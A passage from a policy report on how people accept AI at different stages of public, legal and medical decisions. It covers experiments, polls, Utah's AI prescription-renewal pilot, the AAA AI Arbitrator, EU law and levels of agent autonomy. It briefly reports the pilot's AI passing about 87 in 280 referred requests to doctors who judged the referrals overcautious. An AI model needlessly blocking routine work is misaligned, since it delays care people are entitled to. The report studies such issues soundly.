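Participants responded best when the operating officials had to answer for the decision and worst when the AI system did. Trust was 0.30 points higher with the officials than with the developers. Fairness ratings were not reliably higher with the developers than with the AI system, so participants did not simply want any human to take the blame. They may have preferred the officials because the officials had confirmed the payment.

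Participants also preferred citizens to hold the responsible party to account. Trust was 0.12 points higher with citizens in that role than with political leaders, and 0.18 points higher than with experts. Wang and colleagues expected experts to earn the most trust because they understand the technology. The researchers suggest that people in China associate experts with the government, so the result may not hold in other countries.

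All these effects are small, at most about 0.15 standard deviations. But nothing went wrong in the story, and people may care much more about who is responsible after a mistake has cost them money. The experiment also had no version in which officials worked without AI, and staff confirmed the payment in every version. It therefore shows who people want to be responsible for a decision involving AI, but not how much of the human-AI fairness gap comes from having nobody to hold responsible.

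That explanation would fit the finding by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues that giving a human the final say removes the gap even when the review is minimal. If people mainly want someone to answer for the decision, the time that person spent on the file matters less. But participants may also have thought that a brief look would catch the worst mistakes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could describe a fully automated decision and vary only whether a named official must answer an appeal and face consequences for errors.

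Responsibility belongs mainly to the final decision, because that is the one the claimant would challenge. But the official who signs it may have little control over the earlier stages. Wang and colleagues warn that officials can become scapegoats for systems they can neither understand nor control. If the software ranked the physiotherapist's report too low, the official who signed the refusal may be unable to explain why, and the claimant would need someone with the power to reopen the file.

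## Do people act on these views, and are the views changing?

Most participants in these studies judged an imagined case and had nothing to lose. When experimenters put money at stake and offered a real choice, participants chose the machine more readily than the surveys suggest. Services that use AI at a late stage of a decision are new, and their users have volunteered. Two repeated polls suggest that people became less open to AI while the technology improved.

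### Choosing who punishes you

Locci and Massoni (2025) ran a game of 20 rounds in groups of five (*Judged by Robots*, *Review of Law & Economics*). In each round, four members received 200 points each and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each point contributed paid all four of them half a point. The fifth member, an external observer, only handed out punishments. Anyone who contributed less than the full 200 points lost some points as a penalty, and chose whether a computer or the observer would impose it. One random round counted for payment, at 3.7 cents a point.

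Breaking the rule usually lost players money. A player who held back 100 points gained 50, because the project would have returned only 50 of them. The standard penalty of 95 points turned that gain into a loss of 45 points, or about €1.70. The three versions of the game differed in what players knew about the penalties.

| Version | Computer's penalty for contributing 100 | Observer's penalty for contributing 100 | Average contribution |
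|---|---|---|---|
| One known penalty | 95 | 95 | 166.1 |
| Two known penalties | 95 or 150, at random | 95 or 150, as the observer chooses | 159.1 |
| Unknown penalty | Players not told | Players not told | 159.5 |

Average contributions did not differ significantly between the versions. These averages don't show whether a human or a machine deters people more, because rule-breakers in every version could choose either one, and they chose after contributing. The share of players who broke the rule did vary. Other things being equal, players were 18 percentage points more likely to contribute less than 200 when they knew the two possible penalties than when they knew nothing about the penalty.

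In *Perceptions of Justice* (2025), a survey experiment, participants read about someone who left dog waste on the street and someone who lit a fire in a dry area. Overall, they expected the same punishment to deter more when AI imposed it than when a human judge did, although the difference was less consistent when the researchers analysed each offence separately. To find out whether participants are right, researchers would have to assign people to a human or an AI judge before those people decide whether to break a rule.

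The choice of punisher tells us more. Players who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. Some of them may simply have been working out the odds. In the version with two known penalties, a player who contributed 100 points would lose (95 + 150) / 2 = 122.5 points to the computer on average. If the observer picked the harsher penalty with probability *p*, the expected loss would be

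95 + 55*p*,

which is more than 122.5 only if *p* is above one half. A player who cared only about money should therefore choose the computer if the observer seemed likely to be harsh more often than not. Someone who had contributed almost nothing had reason to expect that. Like the Americans who preferred a traffic camera to a police officer, these players may have been avoiding a particular human more than trusting a machine.

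Players also rated how fair their punishment was. Locci and Massoni compared the human and the computer separately for mild and severe penalties in each version, and five of the six comparisons showed no reliable difference. The exception was the mild penalty in the version with two known penalties, which players found fairer when the observer had chosen it over the harsher one than when the computer had picked it at random. They seem to have given the observer credit for being lenient rather than just for being human.

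This differs greatly from the vignette experiments, in which participants nearly always rated the machine as less fair. One reason may be that the players had picked their punisher, so those who rated the computer had wanted it, whereas John Smith never chose his robot judge. The computer also had a much simpler job than a judge, because it only applied a table or tossed a coin and did not have to understand a marriage or a motive. The sample was small too, with 1,761 contributions over 20 rounds, or roughly 90 contributors, so the study could easily have missed a modest gap in fairness ratings.

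Another experiment suggests that people can choose a machine and still be less satisfied with its decisions. In *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), participants chose whether a human or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute money. More than 60% chose the algorithm, and a wish to avoid bias did not explain why. Participants rated both sets of decisions as equally fair but were less satisfied with the algorithm's. An authority that counted only how many people chose its automated service would miss the lower satisfaction.

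### Using AI for yourself

What people think and what they do also seem to differ in health care. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned a poll of 1,007 US adults in January 2026 and compared it with the same poll from 2024. The share open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% to 42%. Yet 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional.

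The fall is too large to be sampling error. The margin of error in 2026 was 3.5 points, and if it was similar in 2024, the margin for the difference between the two polls is about 5 points.

The 51% figure is less certain. The medical center presents it as a share of all the adults surveyed, but CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* describes a Pew poll in which only 22% had used AI chatbots to gather health information. Both figures are unlikely to be true of all adults unless people understood the questions very differently. The 51% may describe only respondents who use AI. If half of adults use it, that would be about a quarter of all adults, close to Pew's figure. Respondents also decided for themselves which decisions were important, so the 51% may include choices as different as staying home with a cough and stopping a heart drug.

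Even if the 51% does apply to all adults, most of these users may not be contradicting themselves. Since 42% of adults are open to AI in their care, at least 9% must have relied on it for a decision without being open to it, but the other users could all be among the 42%. The poll also found that people use AI more for the early stages. While 62% had used it to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care and 44% to explain a test result or diagnosis, only 25% had used it to compare treatments or help make a treatment decision.

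There are also good reasons to use a chatbot at home but object to one in the clinic. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, ask again or go to a doctor. A patient whose hospital has installed AI may not even know when it was used. Late at night, the alternative to a chatbot may be no advice at all, while in the clinic it is a doctor who is already there. Patients may also suspect that when a hospital uses AI to save time, the hospital benefits and they don't.

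If choice matters this much, we can't infer from widespread private use of AI that people will accept it from an authority.

### Arbitration by AI

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. It was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. In Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Both systems do most of the work at every stage before the final decision, which a person still makes.

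| Stage | AI Arbitrator | Prescription renewal in Utah, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding | AI summarises the filings and builds a timeline; the parties correct it | AI asks about medical history and checks a pharmacy database |
| Analysis | AI analyses each issue; a human arbitrator can edit the issues and comment on the analysis | AI checks for problems such as drug interactions |
| Recommendation | AI drafts an award with reasons | AI recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor |
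| Final decision | The arbitrator edits the draft and signs it | A clinician authorises every request |

As of March 2026, a few months after its launch, the AI Arbitrator had not issued any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). One reason is that both parties have to agree to use it. If 30% of parties were willing, each independently of the other side, both would agree in 9% of disputes (0.3 × 0.3). In practice, one side often gains from delay or hopes for a sympathetic human, so the share might be lower. The lack of awards is therefore weak evidence that people dislike the tool. Quinn Emanuel says companies may start writing contracts that require a human arbitrator, which would be a clearer sign of resistance.

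There is a little evidence on satisfaction. In *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Bridget McCormack, who leads the AAA, told Feiner that parties like feeling heard when the tool asks each side to confirm that it has understood the facts. This fits Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's finding that a hearing makes even an algorithm seem fairer. But McCormack's organisation sells the service, and Feiner reports no figures. Parties who feel heard during a case may also feel differently after losing it.

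People can also challenge an award because of how the arbitrator used AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator relied too much on AI, even though a human had formally signed it.

### Prescription renewals by AI

Utah's AI prescription refill pilot began in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI can renew only drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and it may not handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing every case after seven months. In the second phase, they will check only 10%.

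In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor agreed in about 655 of these and wanted more information in the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and judged all but about 22 ready to approve. The AI passed the remaining 280 requests to a doctor, who considered this overcautious in about 87 cases. Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

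These figures measure the AI's performance, not what patients think of it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but he gave no number. Even a high number would be hard to interpret, because every patient so far has also had a doctor's approval, and those who return may like the convenience but still want that approval. The state says it has no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

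The clearest resistance has come from doctors. In the spring of 2026, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked officials to halt the program (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The board's head said members had learned of it from the news and had no say in it. Institutions have been more enthusiastic. By October, Utah had four pilots of this kind and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Officials also had about 40 new proposals to evaluate (slides in State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*).

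Take-up would be a poor measure of whether people accept automated benefits decisions, because claimants can't take their claim to another office. Appeals are more informative but still ambiguous. Suppose an office refuses 2,000 claims a year and 10% of those claimants appeal, making 200 appeals. After automation, it refuses 3,000 and 8% appeal, making 240. The number of appeals has risen even though each refused claimant is less likely to appeal. The lower rate may mean that claimants are content, or just that they see no point in contesting a computer's decision.

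### How far to trust answers about imagined cases

In real life, people usually judge a procedure after they know how it turned out for them. Many experiments withhold the outcome, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did, or give everyone the same one. This helps isolate the effect of the procedure but makes the results a poor guide to complaints. Locci and Massoni's players judged the observer differently depending on the penalty, and the Germans who read about wind farms judged the process partly by whether they wanted turbines. Among people who have just lost, the human-AI fairness gap could be much larger than in the experiments, or their anger at the result could outweigh it.

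Participants may also understand the word "algorithm" differently. One may picture a formula in a spreadsheet and another a chatbot that can discuss the case, so the average of their answers applies to neither. Even a small difference in labeling can matter. In China, people were more willing to stay with a doctor whose AI was made for medicine than with one who used a general model.

Many of the samples came from online panels, whose members are used to doing paid tasks on a computer and may be more at ease with automated decisions than a typical benefits claimant. Even with random assignment, the gap may differ among people who are old, seriously ill or unable to use a computer. In the large hospital survey, the sickest patients were much less willing to trust AI.

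Much of the data is also old. Horvath and colleagues questioned their panel in 2019, the Lithuanian court survey dates from 2021, and the hospital patients answered in 2023. Even the Aachen triage survey, published in 2026, uses answers from 2022 and 2023. Today many people have used a program that could write a reasoned judgment, and many have read about judges and lawyers who relied on citations that AI had invented. It is hard to say which would affect their answers more.

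### Are people becoming more willing?

The few comparisons over time give conflicting results. Openness fell in the Ohio State polls, and acceptance fell in Baumann and colleagues' Swiss surveys. But aversion to AI had almost disappeared in the most recent consumer research, where people can usually choose another product.

Ravi Tripathi, a physician and chief health informatics officer at Ohio State, attributes the American decline to a normal hype cycle and expects openness to rise again over the next two to five years. The poll offers some support for his explanation. The share of respondents who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%, almost as much as openness did, so people seem to have become less impressed with AI in general. His forecast is a guess, because two polls can't show whether a decline is temporary.

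People might come to trust AI more as they use it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. The title implies that use creates trust, but people who trust AI are also more likely to start using it. Researchers could separate these two effects by following the same people from before they first used AI.

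Several of the main experimental results have held up in studies published since 2025. Demir and colleagues and Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues both found that people rate AI deciding alone as less fair than a human, and that the gap mostly or entirely disappears when a human has the final say. In medicine, new experiments in the United States, Australia and China again found that people want a clinician involved, and the American and Australian experiments also confirmed that accuracy matters a great deal to them.

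The evidence on individual stages is less well confirmed. In both the 2026 survey of 17 tasks and the Lithuanian survey, people wanted more AI in the search for information than in judgments. But no one seems to have repeated the Lithuanian survey, with the same five levels at each stage, since chatbots became common.

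## What follows for handing over more stages as AI becomes more capable?

Because people object least to AI in the early stages of a decision, courts, clinics and public offices could start with AI that searches for and sorts information, and let it recommend or decide only once they have evidence that it does so well. This plan also has practical advantages. Officials who still decide every case can correct the software's early mistakes. The office can compare the software's output with officials' decisions for a year or two before anyone's income depends on it. If the software performs poorly, the office still has staff who know how to do the work.

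These arguments assume that officials can see mistakes made in the early stages of a decision, judge cases independently and keep their skills. Using AI in those stages can undermine all three.

### When triage settles the outcome

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 300 are urgent because the claimant has no other income. AI triage finds 240 of the urgent claims, and officials decide those quickly and correctly. The other 60 wait in the ordinary queue, and officials don't reach them in time. A fifth of the people with urgent claims therefore don't get help when they need it, even though the AI made no final decisions.

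The office could easily overlook this failure. An audit of the officials' urgent decisions would find no errors, because the 60 missing claims never entered that pile. If a share *s* of urgent claims reaches an official in time, and officials decide a share *d* of those correctly, the share of urgent claims that end well is

*s* × *d*.

Here the share is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and better officials cannot raise it. Suppose instead that officials do the triage and find 270 of the 300, and AI then decides these claims alone with 95% accuracy. The share becomes 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so about 257 people get the right decision in time instead of 240. Most people would probably find this second arrangement less acceptable, although it serves more claimants. Other numbers could reverse the result, so an office has to measure both stages to know which arrangement is safer.

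Someone has to look through the pile that the software set aside to find the urgent claims it missed. If the software flagged only the 240, that pile holds 9,760 claims, 60 of them urgent. A random sample of 100 would contain no urgent claims more than half the time. A sample of 500 would contain about three on average, and none less than one time in 20. But an office that found three could conclude only that the pile held between about 12 and 170 urgent claims.

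Some early uses of AI are riskier than others. If the software only suggests an order and officials get through the whole queue in a day, a mistake delays the 60 claimants by a few hours. Software that highlights passages in a file does less harm when it errs than software that chooses which pages the official reads. An office could therefore rank uses of AI by whether a later step can catch a mistake, and give less weight to how early they come. The Australian women who minded AI triage of mammograms more than an AI second reader may have reasoned this way.

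### What people think once they hear about the risks

Public acceptance is not enough evidence for handing over a further stage either, because an office can gain it with very little human involvement. In experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, even a minimal human review closed the fairness gap. An office that handed over another stage whenever surveys showed acceptance could therefore give AI nearly the whole decision, with a person only signing off at the end.

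Acceptance won this way may not last. The working paper *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how people respond when they read about the consequences of relying on AI. Its 1,198 UK participants each read three descriptions, covering tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. Either officials did the work, or AI did much of it and brought benefits such as faster refunds. Some versions added a paragraph about a particular risk. After each description, participants rated, from 1 to 7, their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions.

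| What participants read | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI brings benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI brings benefits, but officials can no longer check it or do without it (dependency) | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI brings benefits, but people can hardly challenge its decisions (contestability) | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI brings benefits, but nobody knows how it decides (assessability) | 2.66 | 5.43 |

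Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point, but it also made people feel less in control. In the tax version, the AI had only the modest task of checking returns for missing entries and implausible values, yet the sense of lost control rose by 0.35 points. Even the first step of a staged plan may therefore make people feel less in control. Mentioning a risk as well lowered trust to about one point below its level with the benefits alone, a drop roughly twice the gain from reading about them.

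Participants' wishes about the government's use of AI also changed. Among those who read about officials doing the work, 45.4% wanted more. After reading about a risk, between 65.6% and 70.5% of participants wanted less. The working paper also gives 45.4% for an unrelated result, but its regression tables are consistent with the figure given here.

Wuttke and colleagues fear a process they call "failure by success". AI saves time and money at first, so the government extends its use and lets go of the staff who used to do the work. Later, the remaining officials can neither check the software nor manage without it, citizens struggle to challenge its decisions, and trust falls. *New development principal–agent issues when governments embrace AI* (2026) describes a similar process, "delegation drift", and attributes it to governments knowing too little about what the AI does and to a mismatch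 between the AI's goals and their own.

Dependency is the most serious of these risks for a staged plan, because an office that hands over stages based on evidence must also be able to take them back. In the tax version, the authority had laid off many of its auditors. When the AI made systematic errors in the returns of self-employed people, nobody left had the expertise to find the cause.

The experiment supports only part of this account. Wuttke and colleagues didn't follow anyone over time, so they showed how people react to a description of failure, but not that success leads to failure. The descriptions were also strongly worded. Most of the added paragraphs described an office where things had already gone wrong, and one said the tax authority was "at the mercy of the AI system". People would presumably also lose trust in an office without AI that dismissed its experts or hid its criteria.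 A version in which a human contractor caused the same problems would show how much the AI itself matters.

The rise in trust has a similar weakness, because the officials in the comparison were slow and sometimes made mistakes. The effects on trust also varied between areas. In the welfare version, trust fell by only 0.24 points after the paragraph on dependency and 0.20 after the one on contestability, and either drop could be due to chance. But participants' sense of lost control rose by more than a point after each paragraph.

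The tax and welfare versions of the contestability paragraph come close to testing nominal oversight. They described a system in which a human officially had to approve every decision, but staff cuts had left so few officials that most decisions went through without a real review. People who read these versions reacted badly, whereas participants in the study by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues accepted a brief review. Both results make sense if people trust a reviewer until they learn that the review is a formality. However, the paragraph also described appeals as slow and difficult, so we cannot tell how much of the reaction was to the missing review.

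### The cost of keeping a person at the end

Another objection is that a staged plan is too cautious. Leaving the final decision to a human can make results worse, as when a reviewer overturns more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Those extra mistakes harm claimants, including claimants who told a survey that they preferred a human.

Human decisions also take time. Suppose officials take four weeks longer than software to decide each claim. Out of 10,000 claimants, officials wrongly refuse 300 and the software wrongly refuses 500, and a successful appeal takes eight weeks. With officials, claimants wait 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 weeks for decisions, plus 300 × 8 = 2,400 weeks for appeals. With the software, they wait only for appeals, for a total of 500 × 8 = 4,000 weeks. Using the software cuts total waiting time by about 90%, even though it makes more mistakes.

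This calculation assumes that everyone the office wrongly refuses will appeal and win. If only one in ten does, the software leaves 450 people without money they are entitled to, while the officials leave 270. The case for automating the final decision therefore depends heavily on how well appeals work.

An office can avoid some of this trade-off by splitting the final decision. Software could grant straightforward claims and pass all the others to an official, so that a human analyses the file before anyone is refused. If the software grants 7,000 of 10,000 claims and officials spend 40 minutes on each of the rest, they need 2,000 hours instead of the roughly 6,700 they would need for all of them. The AI in Utah's prescription pilot similarly either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor.

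Under such a plan, AI takes over part of the final stage quite early, before it is trusted to refuse anyone. The office would still need to check whether the software readily approves claims from some groups while sending those from others to the slower queue. Wuttke and colleagues' welfare version, which mentioned quick approval of straightforward cases, raised trust by 0.67 points. But it also promised several other improvements, so quick approval may not be the reason.

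### Where European law draws the lines

European law already treats some stages differently from others. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Read literally, the article restricts only the final decision, so an office could automate every earlier stage and have an official sign the result.

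The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed much of that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's score was itself a decision under Article 22, because it played a determining role in whether she got credit. Banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

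The CJEU rejected the argument that calculating a score is only a preparatory step. If it had accepted that argument, SCHUFA might not have had to explain the result to the woman, because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have explained it, because it generally does not know how the agency calculates the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

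By this reasoning, the software's estimate of how many hours the worker with the injured back can work could count as the legal decision if officials nearly always follow it. That is less certain when the office runs the software itself, since the judges stressed that their case involved three parties. They also did not say how often officials would have to depart from a score before it stops being the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the judges relied on the German court's account of how strongly lenders depended on the score. Each office would need its own evidence of how strongly its officials depend on the software.

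The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which are subject to duties on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, systems for emergency patient triage, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Barysė and Sarel's respondents were most willing to automate legal research, so lawmakers and the public do not agree on which stages are harmless.

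Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. It can cover narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting documents, and preparatory tasks, such as indexing or translating files. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's health, economic situation or performance at work. An estimate of how many hours a claimant can work fits that definition, so the system would remain high-risk even though an official makes the decision afterwards.

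It is harder to say whether the exemption covers the software that ranked the physiotherapist's report too low. Its supplier could argue that it only sorts documents, although in that example the sorting largely determined the outcome. The supplier is also the first to assess whether the exemption applies.

Under recital 61 of the Act, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision. The recital excludes purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, from the high-risk group. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves, so recital 61 is weaker than a ban on AI judges.

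Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 22 already applies, and its current text stands until lawmakers agree on a new law. They are negotiating changes to the GDPR in a separate package on data. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft by member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The governments agreed their common position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

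### Agents that run every stage

The stages are easiest to tell apart when different people or programs carry them out. But an AI agent, which uses tools such as a browser or a database to complete a task, can carry out all of them in one process. An agent handling a disability claim could request the medical reports, estimate the claimant's capacity for work, draft a refusal and send it.

The agent might also move back and forth between stages. If it decides early that the claimant could manage a desk job, it might look for more evidence about desk jobs and never ask how long she can sit. An official who receives a complete file with a draft letter would find it hard to see where the reasoning went wrong. Survey respondents who accepted AI in fact-finding were mostly imagining a program that hands its results to a person, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would accept such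 an agent.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user. The table applies its five levels to a benefits office.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does with a claim | What the official can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Searches or summarises when the official asks | Plan and control the whole process |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
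| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Pause the agent and request changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone, except when it is stuck or meets a specified risk | Approve or refuse when the agent asks |
| 5. Observer | Plans and decides everything | Monitor the process |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, whatever its capabilities. An agent that could process a claim alone can still stop after collecting the documents and wait for an official. Better AI therefore lets an office hand over more stages but doesn't force it to, although the office may feel pressure to save the time each stop takes. Feng and colleagues consider the lowest level of autonomy well suited to high-stakes work that requires expertise.

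A user's ability to take a task back from an AI agent falls most between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 user, the collaborator, can take over whenever the agent goes wrong, but a level 3 user, the consultant, may only be able to send it messages. An office that wants to keep its decisions reversible should probably worry about this step as much as about the step from recommending to deciding.

Level 4 has the same problem as triage. An agent that consults an official only about risky cases has to recognise which cases are risky. If it wrongly dismissed a physiotherapist's report as irrelevant, it would not ask the official about it, just as the triage software never flagged the 60 urgent claims.

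The levels also leave out the claimant. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be a person or another AI. In a benefits office, the user would be an official or a program that passes on the day's claims, so "the user approved it" could mean that one program approved another's work. Even an agent that leaves the official in full control could give the claimant no chance to add evidence.

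*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, sets a maximum level for each kind of action in each phase of the work. Separate limits like these would suit a benefits office better than one level for the whole agent. The office could let an agent lead the collection of wage records but help with a refusal only when an official asks. It could enforce these limits by restricting the agent's tools, since an agent without access to the payment system cannot stop anyone's payments.

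Offices that buy agents will have to check what the levels mean in each contract. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, two of which use "consultant" in nearly opposite ways. On one, the AI is a consultant that helps only when a human calls on it, while on Feng and colleagues' scale, the AI leads and the human is the consultant.

### What to measure before the next step

Before handing over another stage, an office would need to know how accurate the whole process is. It could take a random sample of claims, including those the software set aside, and have officials analyse them from scratch without seeing the software's output. Comparing the results would reveal mistakes in triage, fact-finding and the final decision. The office should also compare error rates between groups of claimants, because accuracy can be good on average but poor for people with unusual working lives.

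When a case has no single right answer, software could be judged against how often two officials agree when they analyse the same file separately. If they agree on 80% of hardship claims, software that agrees with each of them 80% of the time is about as consistent with them as a colleague would be. But it may reproduce the officials' prejudices, so agreement alone would be weak grounds for letting it decide.

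The office also needs to know whether its reviewers correct the software's mistakes. It could mix 100 test files with wrong recommendations into their ordinary work and count how many they correct. If they correct 80, their true correction rate is probably within about eight percentage points of 80%. The test should also include correct recommendations, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. If reviewers catch few mistakes, their presence may reassure the public, but it does not make it safe to hand over the stage before theirs.

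Successful appeals show whether claimants can correct the mistakes that remain, but only if the office also estimates how many mistakes there are. Suppose it refuses 2,000 claims, and rechecking a random sample suggests that 5% of the refusals, or 100, are wrong. If 30 people appeal and 20 win, appeals have corrected only a fifth of the estimated errors, even though two-thirds of appeals succeeded. Before letting software refuse claims, the office should find out why the other 80 wrongly refused people did not win an appeal, and perhaps reopen some cases itself.

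Finally, the office has to be able to take the task back. It can test this by switching the software off for a week and recording how many claims its staff process and how many they get wrong. To keep their skills, officials could analyse 5% of each year's claims from scratch. In an office with 10,000 claims a year and four officials, each would analyse 125, or two to three a week. If the office had no trained staff and needed six months to train new ones, 5,000 claims would be waiting before the first new official was ready.

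The office should set its standards for each measure before it sees the results, including the point at which it would return a stage to people. It could then publish the results and ask the public again. Someone who knows that reviewers spend two minutes on a file and catch 30% of the software's mistakes may accept or reject the arrangement, but either way they would be judging the review the office actually provides.
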